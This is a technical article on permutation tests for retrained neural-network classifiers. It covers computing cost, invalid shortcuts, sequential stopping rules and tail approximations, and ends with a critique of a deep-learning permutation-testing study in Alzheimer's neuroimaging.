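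Most equivalence tests rely on the t-distribution, which lets them work with very few runs when the variation is small. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (2026) trained four language model designs with three seeds each and showed that two of them were equivalent within 0.01 units of loss (p = 0.003). Paired seeds also allow a sign-flip version if the differences are symmetric about their average. The researcher subtracts the margin δ from every difference and flips the signs for one test, then adds δ to every original difference and flips the signs for the other. Both tests are one-sided, so the smallest p-value with k seeds is 1/2ᵏ, which is 0.031 for five seeds. The procedure therefore needs at least five seeds to demonstrate equivalence at the 5% level, and with exactly five, all the differences must lie within the margin.

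## Training a network again for every shuffle

Testing whether a training procedure beats chance can take far more computing than comparing two procedures over a few seeds, because every shuffle of the labels means repeating the whole analysis. With K folds, B shuffles and one analysis of the true labels, the number of training runs is

(B + 1) × K.

A test with 999 shuffles and ten folds needs 10,000 training runs. If each run takes ten minutes, one machine needs 69 days. With 19 shuffles, the test needs 200 runs, which take 33 hours. The shuffles don't depend on each other, so 100 machines could finish the larger job in 17 hours, but the researcher would still pay for 1,667 hours of computing. Using two folds instead of ten cuts the 10,000 runs to 2,000, and each run is shorter because the network trains on fewer cases.

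Ganz and Konukoglu (2017), in *Permutation tests for classification: Revisited*, noted that researchers often skip permutation tests because retraining for every shuffle takes so much computation, especially with neural networks. Many methods reduce this computation, but some of the most tempting ones make the test invalid.

### Treating true and shuffled labels alike

Training a network is partly random, so the score depends on the seed as well as the labels. The proof that a permutation test is valid requires the scores from the true and shuffled labels to be exchangeable under the null hypothesis. They are exchangeable if the researcher draws a fresh seed for every run, because each labelling then gets its own seed from the same distribution. They are also exchangeable if every run uses the same seed, because the score is then the same function of the labels each time. Small rounding differences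 between runs don't invalidate the test, because they affect true and shuffled labels in the same way.

The researcher can also average over several seeds, but has to do so for every shuffle. Suppose that all the variation in the shuffled scores comes from the seed and follows a bell curve, and that a real effect raises the average score by one standard deviation. With one seed per labelling, a test at the 5% level detects the effect 26% of the time. Averaging 20 seeds for every labelling raises the detection rate to more than 99%, but requires 20 times as many training runs. Averaging 20 seeds for only the true labels lowers the rate from 26% to 0.2%, because the test then compares a stable average with the best of many noisy single runs.

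Averaging over several runs for the true labels but not for the shuffled ones can also cause false positives. A network trained on unbalanced data sometimes assigns every case to the same class, which makes its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracies in the two classes, exactly 50%. Suppose this happens in 94% of runs when the labels carry no information, while 3% of runs score above 50% and 3% below, by varying amounts. An average of 20 runs is then above 50% about 35% of the time. Each such average is higher than at least about 97% of the single runs with shuffled labels, so the false positive rate is about 35%.

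Keeping the best seed is worse. If a researcher trains with 20 seeds on the true labels, keeps the best result and trains once per shuffle, each of the 20 runs has a 5% chance of landing among the top 5% of shuffled scores. When seed noise dominates, the false positive rate is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64.

If the seed hardly matters, the 20 scores are nearly equal and the false positive rate stays close to 5%. The same selection can happen by accident, for example if someone restarts failed runs with a new seed when training on the true labels but not when training on shuffled ones.

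Tuning raises the same problem. Many researchers stop training when the score on a validation set, cases set aside for such decisions, stops improving. This is valid if they apply the same rule in every shuffle, using that shuffle's validation labels, but not if they find that the true labels do best after 37 passes through the data and then train every shuffle for 37 passes. If the researcher picked the best of ten stopping points and their scores were unrelated, the false positive rate would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. Scores from neighbouring stopping points are usually similar, so the real rate would be lower.

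Repeating a search over 20 combinations of settings for every shuffle would turn 10,000 runs into 200,000, or almost four years of computing at ten minutes each. It is faster to choose the settings in advance or tune them on people who take no further part in the study. Those settings don't depend on the labels in the test, so the researcher can use them for every shuffle.

The rule also applies to corrections made after training. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) looked for signs that a language model had seen benchmark questions during training. Braun trained linear classifiers on the model's internal activations to tell suspect questions from reference questions, then corrected the result with a baseline estimated from a split of the reference questions. Braun treated this baseline as a known number in the shuffles, and one comparison gave p = 0.0075. When Braun estimated the baseline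 again from other random splits, it varied 1.30 to 1.56 times as much as the shuffled scores did. Including that variation raised the p-value to 0.0745.

### What few shuffles cost

A test with 19 shuffles is valid at the 5% level. It rejects the null hypothesis only if the true labels give a higher score than every shuffle, which gives p = 1/20. But the result depends heavily on which shuffles the computer draws.

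Let q be the p-value from all possible shuffles, which is also the probability that a random shuffle does at least as well as the true labels. With 19 shuffles, the test rejects at the 5% level only if none of them does at least as well. This has probability (1 − q)¹⁹, which is 0.56 if q is 0.03. With 99 shuffles, the test still rejects if up to four do at least as well, and the probability rises to 0.82. The table gives the probability of rejecting at the 5% level and the computing time, assuming ten folds and ten-minute runs on one machine.

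| Shuffles | Training runs | Time | q = 0.01 | q = 0.03 | q = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 200 | 33 hours | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| 39 | 400 | 2.8 days | 0.94 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| 99 | 1,000 | 6.9 days | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| 199 | 2,000 | 14 days | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| 999 | 10,000 | 69 days | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The last column contains rejections that the full set of shuffles would not support, but the test is still valid. This is because, when the null hypothesis is true and there are no ties, q is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the average of (1 − q)¹⁹ over that range is exactly 1/20.

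The average loss of power is smaller than the middle column suggests, because many real effects have a q far below 0.03. If the scores follow a bell curve and the test would have 80% power with all possible shuffles, it has about 72% with 19 and 78% with 99. Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues (2016), in *Faster permutation inference in brain imaging*, also found that using fewer shuffles had little effect on power in their simulations, but increased what they call the resampling risk, the chance that another analysis of the same data leads to the opposite decision. For one network, 99 shuffles are therefore a reasonable compromise, and going from 99 to 999 mostly makes borderline results more repeatable.

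A test at level α needs at least 1/α − 1 shuffles, which is 99 for α = 0.01. A Bonferroni correction raises this minimum when several networks are tested, because it divides α by the number of tests. At an overall level of 0.05, ten networks need at least 199 shuffles each. With ten folds, that is 20,000 training runs in total, including the runs on unshuffled data.

### Stopping before the last shuffle

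Often the outcome is clear long before the last shuffle. If five of the first 12 shuffles do at least as well as the true labels, a test with 99 shuffles can no longer be significant at the 5% level. Julian Besag and Peter Clifford turned this observation into a stopping rule. The researcher decides in advance on a number of losses h, where a loss is a shuffle that does at least as well as the true labels, and on a maximum number of shuffles B. If the h-th loss comes at shuffle t, the researcher stops and reports

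p = h/t.

Otherwise the researcher runs all B shuffles and uses the ordinary formula. In the example, h is 5 and p is 5/12, or 0.42.

With h = 5 and B = 99, this rule always gives the same decision at the 5% level as running all 99 shuffles. Under the null hypothesis, the probability of having fewer than five losses after t shuffles is 5/(t + 1) for t ≥ 4. Summing these probabilities over t gives an average of about 19 or 20 shuffles instead of 99. The corresponding rule for 19 shuffles stops at the first loss and needs 3.5 on average.

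The rule saves nothing when the network has learned something real, because losses are then rare. A researcher could stop once the remaining shuffles can't change the decision, but if there are no losses, that happens only after 95 of the 99 shuffles. Calculating the ordinary p-value after every shuffle and stopping as soon as it falls to 0.05 isn't valid, because this rejects about 8% of true null hypotheses within 999 shuffles.

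Fischer and Ramdas (2024), in *Sequential Monte-Carlo testing by betting*, developed a test that can stop at any time, in either direction. An imaginary gambler starts with one dollar and bets before each shuffle on whether the true labels will beat it. If there have been L losses in the first t − 1 shuffles and the null hypothesis is true, the next shuffle is a loss with probability

(L + 1)/(t + 1).

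The payouts are set so that the gambler breaks even on average at these odds. In such a game, the probability of ever turning one dollar into 1/α dollars is at most α. The researcher can therefore reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level as soon as the gambler has 20 dollars, however many shuffles that takes.

The most aggressive gambler bets everything on a win each time, so a single loss leaves the gambler with nothing. The first win doubles the money, the second multiplies it by 3/2 and the third by 4/3, so after t straight wins the gambler has t + 1 dollars. Nineteen wins in a row are enough to reject.

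Fischer and Ramdas recommend more cautious strategies. One of them, the binomial mixture strategy, has a simple formula for the gambler's wealth after t shuffles with L losses:

W = P(X > L)/c,

where X is the number of heads in t + 1 tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability c. The researcher chooses a value of c slightly below α. With c = 0.04, a run with one loss could go like this:

| Shuffles so far | Losses | Wealth in dollars |
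|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 9.0 |
| 20 | 0 | 14.4 |
| 21 | 1 | 5.5 |
| 40 | 1 | 12.3 |
| 60 | 1 | 17.7 |
| 73 | 1 | 20.0 |

The gambler loses more than half the money with the loss at shuffle 21 but recovers, and the test rejects at shuffle 73. Without that loss, the test would have rejected at shuffle 39. With ten folds and ten-minute runs, reaching shuffle 39 takes 2.8 days, compared with 6.9 days for 99 shuffles. The gambler's wealth depends only on the numbers of shuffles and losses, so a researcher with 20 machines can run 20 shuffles at a time and update the wealth after each batch.

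Fischer and Ramdas suggest also stopping the test, without finding an effect, when the wealth falls below α, because a recovery to 20 dollars is then very unlikely. In this version, a loss on the first shuffle leaves 4 cents and ends the test. Stopping this way can't cause a false positive, but it occasionally means missing a real effect.

Fischer and Ramdas ran each sequential test 1,000 times, without the rule for giving up, on real data in which 18 of 32 treated patients and 5 of 21 untreated patients had a successful outcome. An exact test on these data gave p = 0.026. The binomial mixture strategy needed 147 shuffles on average and a simpler betting strategy needed 85, and both rejected the null hypothesis in every run. Besag and Clifford's rule with h = 10 needed 200 shuffles and failed to reject it in 3 of the 1,000 runs. In simulations with at most 1,000 shuffles, however, the betting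 strategies had slightly lower power than Besag and Clifford's rule at the 5% level, and the mixture strategy lost more power at the 1% level.

When researchers test many hypotheses, the threshold for each one can depend on the results of the others. Fischer, Barry and Ramdas (2024), in *Multiple testing with anytime-valid Monte-Carlo p-values*, therefore extended Besag and Clifford's rule so that it gives a valid p-value at any time. Before the h-th loss, the p-value is

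p = h/(t + h − L),

which is what the original rule would give if every later shuffle were a loss. With h = 10 and no losses, the test can reject after 190 shuffles if the threshold turns out to be 0.05, and after 990 if it is 0.01. An ordinary test with 999 shuffles needs at least 950 to be sure of rejecting at 0.05.

### Choosing a small group of shuffles

Random shuffles can waste training runs, because some happen to resemble the true labelling, and a network trained on one of these tends to score well even when the effect is real. *More Efficient Exact Group-Invariance Testing* (Koning and Hemerik, 2022) replaces random shuffles with a small, carefully chosen set. As in any permutation test, the set has to be a group.

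Suppose a study has four matched pairs, each with one patient and one control, and shuffling swaps the labels within some of the pairs. One suitable set contains four shuffles: swapping nothing, swapping pairs 2 and 4, swapping pairs 3 and 4, and swapping pairs 2 and 3. Combining any of these shuffles gives another shuffle in the set. For example, swapping pairs 2 and 4 and then pairs 3 and 4 has the same effect as swapping pairs 2 and 3, because pair 4 returns to its original labels.

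The same construction for 32 pairs gives 32 arrangements, and each one except the true labelling swaps exactly 16 pairs. The researcher trains on the 31 shuffled labellings and rejects the null hypothesis at the 5% level if the true labelling scores best. Under the null hypothesis, this has a probability of 1/32, or 3.1%. Unlike the "balanced" permutations that can produce too many false positives, this set is a group, so the usual proof applies. The result also doesn't depend on a random draw, so another researcher with the same data, software and seeds will get the same p-value.

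For data modelled as a fixed signal plus noise, Koning and Hemerik found that such tests usually had more power than tests with the same number of random shuffles. In *Cheap Permutation Testing*, Domingo-Enrich, Dwivedi and Mackey (2025) say it is an open question whether the gain carries over to other settings. For a retrained network the gain may well be small, since a random shuffle of 32 pairs already swaps between 11 and 21 of them about 95% of the time. The test remains valid either way, and someone who can run only about 30 shuffles risks little by trying it.

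### Fitting a curve to the shuffled scores

With 19 shuffles, the p-value is 0.05 whether the true labels win narrowly or by a wide margin. Fitting a smooth curve to the shuffled scores makes use of the margin. One method fits a Gamma distribution, a flexible skewed curve, to all the scores. Another fits only the scores above some threshold u, using the generalised Pareto distribution. If k of the B shuffled scores exceed u and the true labels exceed it by y, the estimated p-value is

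p = (k/B) × (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ),

where σ sets the scale of the tail and ξ its shape. When ξ is 0, the second factor becomes e^(−y/σ).

Suppose a network scores above 55% on 250 of 1,000 shuffles and 70% on the true labels, and the fit gives ξ = 0 and σ = 2 percentage points. The estimated p-value is then 0.25 × e^(−7.5), or about 0.00014, whereas counting shuffles cannot give less than 0.001. If the fit instead gives ξ = −0.2 and σ = 2.5 points, the curve ends at 67.5%, below the true-label score, so the estimated p-value is zero.

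In *permApprox*, Peschel, Boulesteix and colleagues (2026) simulated t-tests with 1,000 shuffles and 50 cases per group, and found that an older version of the Pareto method gave a p-value of zero in nearly half of them. Their own version forces the curve to extend beyond the observed score. Its p-values stayed closer to the exact ones than those of the other methods. The Gamma fit overestimated p-values by more as the samples grew.

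Ganz and Konukoglu tried both kinds of curve on classification with small and unbalanced data sets, and concluded that both were suitable. I expect the curves to help less with networks that take a long time to train.

By default, Peschel and colleagues' software starts the fit with at least 250 scores above the threshold, so the test needs more than 250 shuffles. With ten folds and ten-minute runs, that takes over 17 days of training. The method is useful for reaching very small p-values, but it still requires the first few hundred shuffles.

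Fitting a curve to fewer scores is possible but risky. Suppose the scores from 19 shuffles average 50% with a standard deviation of 4 points, and the network trained on the true labels scores 66%. A bell curve fitted to the shuffled scores gives p = 0.00003. Allowing for uncertainty in the average and standard deviation raises this to about 0.0005. Both figures assume that scores follow the bell curve far beyond the highest shuffled score.

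Winkler and colleagues found that the false positive rate for single tests was too high if they left the true labels' score out of the fit and used fewer than about 500 shuffles for the Gamma curve or 1,000 for the Pareto tail. Including that score made the p-values too large. The Gamma fit also requires the scores to have a single peak, and they may not if the networks sometimes fail to train. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues point out that with any such approximation, the test is no longer guaranteed to be valid with a limited amount of data.

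### Refitting without retraining

For some classifiers, an exact refit costs almost nothing. Ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large weights, predicts a new case x from training features X and labels y as

xᵀ(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy,

where λ is the strength of the penalty. Everything to the left of y depends only on the features. The prediction is therefore a weighted sum of the training labels, and the weights are the same for every shuffle.

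Suppose the only feature has the values 1, 2 and −1 in three training cases, and λ is 2. For a new case with the value 4, the weights on the training labels are 0.5, 1 and −0.5. If the labels are +1, +1 and −1, the prediction is 0.5 + 1 + 0.5 = 2. If a shuffle changes the labels to +1, −1 and +1, three multiplications give the refitted classifier's exact prediction, 0.5 − 1 − 0.5 = −1.

Braun used this shortcut for classifiers trained on the activations of a language model. Braun estimates that 1,000 shuffles take seconds on a laptop for 24 layers, five folds and 1,000 questions in each set. The shortcut doesn't work for logistic regression, whose predictions are not weighted sums of the labels. The folds and the penalty also have to be independent of the true labels, or the researcher has to choose them again for each shuffle.

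Refitting the classifier matters even when it takes little computation. In Braun's simulations with no real effect to detect, a bootstrap that resampled the questions but kept the fitted classifier rejected the null hypothesis in 3.0% to 8.7% of cases at the 5% level, depending on the setting. The permutation test, which refitted the classifier for each shuffle, rejected it in 2.0% to 2.5% of cases.

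The same idea works for a deep network if the researcher trains most of it without labels. The network first learns to turn images into features, for example by filling in hidden parts of each image. The researcher then freezes it and retrains only a small classifier on the features for every shuffle. Shuffling the labels doesn't change the features, so the test is valid. A network already trained on a different set of images, with or without labels, is equally suitable.

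Wadduwage, Jayakody and Zimianitis (2026), in *Beyond Perfect Scores*, measured the time saved by retraining only a small classifier on extracted features. They used microscope images of bacteria from ten strains, five in each of two antibiotic-resistance classes. Retraining the whole network for every shuffle took almost 11 hours. Extracting the features took 12 minutes, and retraining the small classifier for all the shuffles took another 11 minutes. Accuracy fell from 79.9% to 72.0%. Neither result was significant, with p-values of 0.61 and 0.31. In a second task, with a smaller network, the total time fell only from 36 minutes to 23, and accuracy fell from 80.1% to 73.7%.

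Freezing features is invalid if the true labels were used to create them. A researcher might fine-tune the whole network on the true labels, freeze all but the last layer, and retrain that layer for each shuffle. The frozen features would already separate the true classes, which would give the true labels an advantage over every shuffle. Selecting features with the true labels and reusing them for the shuffles is the same mistake.

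### Warm starts and other approximations

A warm start begins training from the weights of an already trained network instead of random ones, so it needs fewer steps. The permutation test remains valid if those weights come from label-free training or another data set, as long as the run with the true labels starts from them too. Using weights from a network trained on the true labels makes the test invalid, because they already contain information about one particular labelling. Starting each shuffle from the weights of the previous one is also invalid in general, since the true labels come first and get the least training.

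One valid warm start is to draw an extra shuffle, train a network on it in full, and start every other run from that network's weights, including the run with the true labels. Under the null hypothesis, the extra shuffle gives no information about which of the other labellings is the true one. However, the starting network has learned a meaningless pattern, which may make a real one harder to learn and so reduce power.

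Other approximations, such as training for five passes instead of 50, using a smaller network or training on a tenth of the cases, also give valid p-values, even if they are inaccurate, as long as the researcher does the same for the true labels. Comparing a fully trained network on the true labels with approximations on the shuffled ones makes the test invalid.

Researchers can also test the same null hypothesis with a classifier that trains quickly, such as a small network or a ridge classifier. If the test rejects the hypothesis, they have shown that the labels are related to the features without retraining the large network. The p-value applies only to the small classifier's score, so they have to establish the large network's accuracy separately. If the test does not reject the hypothesis, the large network might still detect a pattern too complex for the small classifier.

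### Why sums over pairs are different

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues' method lets some permutation tests run with little more computation than calculating the statistic once, but it can't do this when a network is retrained for every shuffle. It applies to statistics that are sums over pairs of cases. A typical example takes the similarity among patients and among controls, and subtracts the similarity between the two groups. Shuffling the labels doesn't change how similar any two people are, only whether their similarity counts as within a group or between groups.

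The method divides the cases into bins and shuffles whole bins. Dividing 10,000 cases into 100 bins groups their 100 million ordered pairs into 10,000 pairs of bins. The computer adds up the similarities for each pair of bins once, and every shuffle combines these 10,000 totals. The test keeps its exact false positive rate. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues proved that its power can stay close to that of the ordinary test even with a fixed number of bins.

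A network's accuracy can't be recalculated from stored parts after a shuffle. Changing one training label changes an update to the weights and the updates that follow, so the prediction for any case may change. Shuffling whole bins of labels would still be valid, but the researcher would have to train a new network for each shuffle.

### Testing one trained network

Not retraining saves the most time. The researcher trains one network, stores its predictions on a held-out set and shuffles only the held-out labels. In the example, this takes one ten-minute training run instead of 69 days, and comparing the stored predictions with 100,000 shuffles of the labels takes seconds. However, the conclusion applies only to this network, not to the procedure that produced it, and the test has low power if the held-out set is small.

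If single runs are unreliable, the researcher can train five networks and average their predicted probabilities. The average is a fixed classifier, so it needs only one test. The researcher has to decide to average them before looking at the held-out scores, because testing all five networks and reporting the best one would again mean choosing a favourable seed.

The shortcut also requires that no group with a shared label appears in both the training and held-out sets. Wadduwage and colleagues showed why with images of handwritten digits. They labelled the digits 0 to 4 as one class and 5 to 9 as the other, and trained a small network that reached 98.5% accuracy. They retrained the network for each of the 252 ways to divide the ten digits into two labelled groups of five. The p-value was 0.91, because a network can learn to separate any five digits from the other five. When they also rotated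 the images in one class by about 45 degrees, so that the classes really differed, the p-value fell to 0.008.

Suppose they had kept the first network and shuffled only the digits' labels in the test set. Swapping even one pair of digits between the classes would have made about a fifth of the answers wrong, so only the true division would have scored 98.5%, and p would have been 1/252, or 0.004. That p-value would have been invalid, because the same ten digits appear in the training set with the same labels. A medical study has the same problem if scans of one patient appear in both the training and test sets.

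## A neural-network example from Alzheimer's research

In *Deep Learning in Current Neuroimaging*, Jiménez-Mesa, Ramírez and colleagues (2021) used three data sets from Alzheimer's research to examine whether permutation tests control false positives and have enough power when the classifier is a deep network and the study has only a few hundred people. They retrained the network for every shuffle. Some of their results are good evidence of real differences between groups, but their checks could not measure the false positive rate or the power.

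Their classifier had two parts. The first was an autoencoder, a network trained without labels to compress each case into a few numbers and rebuild the original from them. The second was a linear support vector machine, which used those numbers to predict each person's group.

The first data set came from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI) and contained maps of grey matter from 417 people. Jiménez-Mesa and colleagues trained the classifier separately on each of ten brain regions that matter in Alzheimer's disease and averaged the ten predicted probabilities. The second data set came from a public prediction contest and had 429 measurements for each of 400 people: healthy people, Alzheimer's patients and two groups with mild cognitive impairment, one of which later developed Alzheimer's. The third came from the Dominantly Inherited Alzheimer Network (DIAN), which studies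 families with mutations that cause the disease. It had 722 measurements for each of 246 people, half of whom carried a mutation. Most were young and had hardly any symptoms, which made the task difficult.

### Two estimates of error

The first error estimate came from ten-fold cross-validation. Jiménez-Mesa and colleagues shuffled the labels 100 times and recorded each fold's error separately, which gave 1,000 null values. For the second estimate, resubstitution with an upper bound, they trained and scored the classifier on everyone, then added an allowance for how much the true error might exceed the training error. They shuffled the labels 1,000 times for this estimate, training once per shuffle. For the real labels, they ran each procedure 20 times and averaged the errors.

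| Data set and groups | Cross-validation accuracy, real / shuffled | p | Resubstitution accuracy, real / shuffled | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADNI, healthy or Alzheimer's | 83.2% / 49.9% | 0.0010 | 83.2% / 53.8% | 0.0010 |
| Contest, healthy or Alzheimer's | 84.6% / 50.7% | 0.0010 | 81.6% / 58.7% | 0.0010 |
| Contest, four groups | 44.0% / 24.9% | 0.0040 | 45.4% / 33.8% | 0.0010 |
| DIAN, carriers or non-carriers | 62.9% / 49.6% | 0.0819 | 63.0% / 56.4% | 0.0020 |

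The table shows resubstitution accuracies before the allowance. They are above chance even with shuffled labels because the classifier can partly fit any labels.

In the ADNI test, none of the 1,000 shuffled folds had an error as low as the average for the real labels, so grey matter in these regions is almost certainly related to the diagnosis. However, the researchers chose the network's layers and other settings using the real labels and kept them for every shuffle, which breaks the rule of treating all labellings alike. That could matter for a borderline result, but it is very unlikely to explain an accuracy of 83%.

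Jiménez-Mesa and colleagues also concluded that the tests had high power, because most of the p-values were 0.0010. But a p-value of 0.0010 means only that no shuffle did as well as the real labels. Each row of the table comes from a single data set, and one small p-value is not an estimate of power.

### What the upper bound changes

The allowance added to the training error is

μ = √(ln(2S/η)/(2n)),

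where n is the number of people, η is the accepted probability that the bound fails, here 0.05, and S depends on the number of features d:

S = C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, d−1).

C(n−1, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n−1. With one feature, S is 1, so for DIAN

μ = √(ln 40/492) = 0.087.

With all 20 features from the autoencoder, μ would be about 0.37, and even a training accuracy of 85% would not guarantee better-than-chance performance. Jiménez-Mesa and colleagues therefore used partial least squares (PLS), which combines the 20 features into one that follows the labels as closely as possible. They did this only for resubstitution, so the two columns of p-values come from different classifiers as well as different ways of estimating error.

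The bound cannot affect the p-value. It depends only on n, d and η, which are the same for every shuffle, so it adds the same 0.087 to every error and leaves their order unchanged. The study's results confirm this, with identical p-values for no bound, this bound and an older bound about three times as large for ADNI. The test is therefore an ordinary permutation test of resubstitution accuracy. Using a single feature avoids the case in which a classifier fits every labelling perfectly.

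The bound lowers the reported accuracy, for example from 63.0% to 54.4% for DIAN, but the study's results with random labels show that a classifier can't be relied on to reach even the lower figure on new people. When the researchers divided healthy people from ADNI into two groups at random, the true accuracy on new people could only be 50%. The corrected accuracy should therefore have exceeded 50% in at most 5% of the shuffles. It averaged 50.3%, with a standard deviation of 4.1 points, so if the scores follow a bell curve, the bound failed about half the time. The same calculation gives a failure rate of about 32% for the contest data and 10% for DIAN.

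The likely reason is that the formula doesn't account for PLS. With one feature, the formula covers a choice between only two classifiers, each the reverse of the other. The real procedure used the labels to choose the weights of 20 features and a cut-off, and for ADNI it did this in ten regions.

### Why cross-validation missed the 5% level in DIAN

For DIAN, the average cross-validated accuracy with the real labels was 0.629. The folds with shuffled labels averaged 0.496, with a standard deviation of 0.098, so the real-label accuracy was 1.36 standard deviations above the shuffled average. If the shuffled-fold accuracies followed a normal distribution, 8.7% of them would be above 0.629, close to the reported p-value of 0.0819.

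But each shuffled score comes from one fold of 24 or 25 people, while the real score is an average over 20 full runs, or 200 folds. Guessing for 25 people gives a standard deviation of 0.10, almost exactly what the study found for the shuffled scores. A like-for-like test would first average the ten folds of each shuffle. The standard deviation of those averages depends on the correlation ρ between folds from the same shuffle, according to the earlier formula for fold differences.

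| Correlation ρ | Standard deviation of ten-fold averages | Real score, in standard deviations above the average shuffle | Approximate p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.031 | 4.3 | 0.00001 |
| 0.1 | 0.042 | 3.1 | 0.0009 |
| 0.3 | 0.059 | 2.2 | 0.013 |

A matched test would probably have been significant, because the p-value would stay above 0.05 only if the correlation were higher than about 0.64. The test would also have needed no more training, since the researchers already had 100 complete cross-validation runs with shuffled labels. Comparing each run's average with the average from one run on the real labels could have given a p-value as low as 1/101.

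Jiménez-Mesa and colleagues concluded that cross-validation had slightly less power than resubstitution, mainly because its test sets were smaller. Each fold is small, but the ten folds of one run together test all 246 people. Most of the difference in DIAN may come from the mismatch instead.

The resubstitution p-value of 0.0020 also comes from comparing an average of 20 runs on the real labels with single runs on shuffled labels. Accuracy with the real labels had a standard deviation of 3.6 points from run to run, larger than the standard deviation of 2.3 points between shuffles. A single run one standard deviation below the average would have scored 59.5%, with a p-value of about 0.09. The results for DIAN are therefore poor evidence that resubstitution is the more powerful method.

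Even a valid, significant result for DIAN might have little to do with the mutations. According to the study's table of participants, 78 of the 123 carriers were men, compared with 49 of the 123 non-carriers. Guessing "carrier" for every man and "non-carrier" for every woman would therefore be right for 152 of the 246 people, or 61.8%, close to the network's cross-validated accuracy of 62.9%. Brain scans contain information about a person's sex, so the network may have learned to tell men from women. Shuffling the labels separately among the men and among the women would test whether the network had found any difference between carriers and non-carriers besides sex.

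### A false positive check that always passes

To check the false positive rate, Jiménez-Mesa and colleagues used only healthy people, or only non-carriers in DIAN. They split them at random into two groups and produced 1,000 null errors as before. They then gave each of these errors its own p-value, the proportion of all 1,000 errors that were no larger than it, counting itself. Finally, they reported the proportion of these p-values at or below 0.05:

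| Data set | Cross-validation | Resubstitution |
|---|---|---|
| ADNI | 0.041 | 0.044 |
| Contest | 0.048 | 0.033 |
| DIAN | 0.030 | 0.044 |

They took these rates as evidence of good control and noted that the rate was also below α at other significance levels, but this method can never give a rate above α. Suppose r of the M errors have a p-value of at most α, and take the largest of those r errors. At least r errors are no larger than it, so its p-value is at least r/M. That p-value is also at most α, so the rate, r/M, cannot exceed α. This holds for any list of numbers, so a rate below α is not evidence of good control.

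Without ties, exactly 50 of the 1,000 errors would have a p-value of 0.05 or less, and the reported rate would always be 5%, but ties lower it. In the contest data, each fold contained ten healthy people, and guessing gets at least eight out of ten right 5.5% of the time. The reported 4.8% is probably the 48 folds with at least eight right. If there had been three more such folds, those with exactly eight right would have had a p-value of 0.051 and would not have counted, and the reported rate would have dropped to about 1%.

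The check fails to detect invalid tests because it ranks the shuffles only among themselves and never compares them with a real labelling. It therefore can't show whether an analysis is biased towards the real labels, for example because its settings were chosen for them.

### Extracting the features once

In a further experiment, Jiménez-Mesa and colleagues extracted the features once from the original data and shuffled the labels only for the support vector machine. This shortcut is sensible with cross-validation because the autoencoder does not use labels. The p-values for ADNI and both contest tasks did not change, while the p-value for DIAN rose from 0.0819 to 0.1179. The experiment still compared single folds with an average of 20 runs.

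The shortcut is invalid with resubstitution because the extracted features included the PLS combination, which the researchers had fitted to the real labels and then reused for every shuffle. In DIAN, the shortcut lowered the average accuracy with shuffled labels from 56.4% to 51.8%, and the p-value from 0.0020 to 0.0010. Jiménez-Mesa and colleagues saw the move towards 50% as natural, since the false labels had not influenced the features. It also means that fitting PLS to the labels being tested still raised the accuracy for the real labels but no longer did so for the shuffled ones.

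The paper's figures allow an estimate of the false-positive rate. With the PLS combination fixed, scores on shuffled labels had a standard deviation of 2.2 points, so any accuracy above about 55.3% would be significant at the 5% level. When PLS was fitted to the shuffled labels, the scores averaged 56.4%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. If both sets of scores are normally distributed, shuffled labels would pass the 55.3% threshold about 68% of the time.

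This version also had reassuring rates in the false positive check, between 0.034 and 0.049 for resubstitution. However, the researchers had replaced PLS with principal component analysis, which ignores labels, so the check omitted the faulty step. Keeping PLS would not have revealed the fault, because the self-ranking method would still have given a rate of at most 5%.

### How to measure the false positive rate

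A proper check of the false positive rate requires running the full test on each of many data sets with no effect, as in the power simulation described earlier. For this study, each data set could be a new sample of healthy people with a random half labelled "patients". The test would have to include the search for network settings, the feature extraction, the runs with the original labels and every shuffle. The proportion of significant results over several hundred samples would be an estimate of the false positive rate.

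If there are too few healthy people for separate samples, the researcher can relabel the same people at random each time. The result then applies only to those people's scans, but it would still expose a mistake such as reusing the PLS combination.

Running this check on 200 data sets would take about 4,100 training runs, plus the search for settings, with resubstitution and Besag and Clifford's stopping rule. The rule takes about 20 shuffles per test on average when there is no effect. For comparison, Jiménez-Mesa and colleagues used 1,000 shuffled runs for each of their checks. Testing their claims about power would require the same procedure with a known effect added to each sample.

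### The group's later work

Jimenez-Mesa, Ramirez and colleagues (2023) later published the study in the journal *Information Fusion* under a new title, *A non-parametric statistical inference framework for Deep Learning in current neuroimaging*. The figures in the journal version may differ from those in the 2021 preprint. There appears to be no published correction or reply.

Some members of the group have since developed a test in which the upper bound does affect the decision. In *Is K-fold Cross Validation the Best Model Selection Method for Machine Learning?*, Gorriz, Martin Clemente and colleagues (2024) add a bound to the cross-validated error and reject the null hypothesis only if the total is below 50%. If there is no effect, the true error is 50%, so a false positive can happen only when the bound fails. A valid bound fails with probability at most η, so the false positive rate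 is also at most η. However, the paper uses η both for this probability and for the 50% threshold, which leaves the guaranteed rate unclear.

Such a test is usually conservative. Suppose a researcher tests a fixed model on 100 held-out cases and uses the 2021 bound for one feature, which is 0.136. The model then needs at least 64 correct answers instead of 59. The false positive rate falls from 4.4% to 0.3%, but the power at a true accuracy of 60% also falls, from 0.62 to 0.24. The 2024 test uses a different bound, which grows with the size of the classifier's weights, but any bound that covers the worst case reduces power in a similar way.

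The 2024 study also improved on the earlier false positive check by testing many independent simulated samples. Gorriz and colleagues found that permutation tests with cross-validation had false positive rates above 5% in some settings, while the new test's rate stayed below 5%. They attributed the excess to small, varied samples and the way cross-validation divides them. But a permutation test is valid however small or varied the sample is, if the people are sampled independently and the whole analysis is repeated for each shuffle.

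The excess probably has other causes. Their p-value formula adds one to the denominator but not to the numerator, which gives a false positive rate of 5.9% with 100 shuffles. Some of the experiments used only 100 samples, so a true rate of 5.9% could come out as 10% by chance. In others, the researchers split a single sample into new folds 100 times. Any chance pattern in that sample affects all 100 results, so the proportion of significant results is not a false positive rate.

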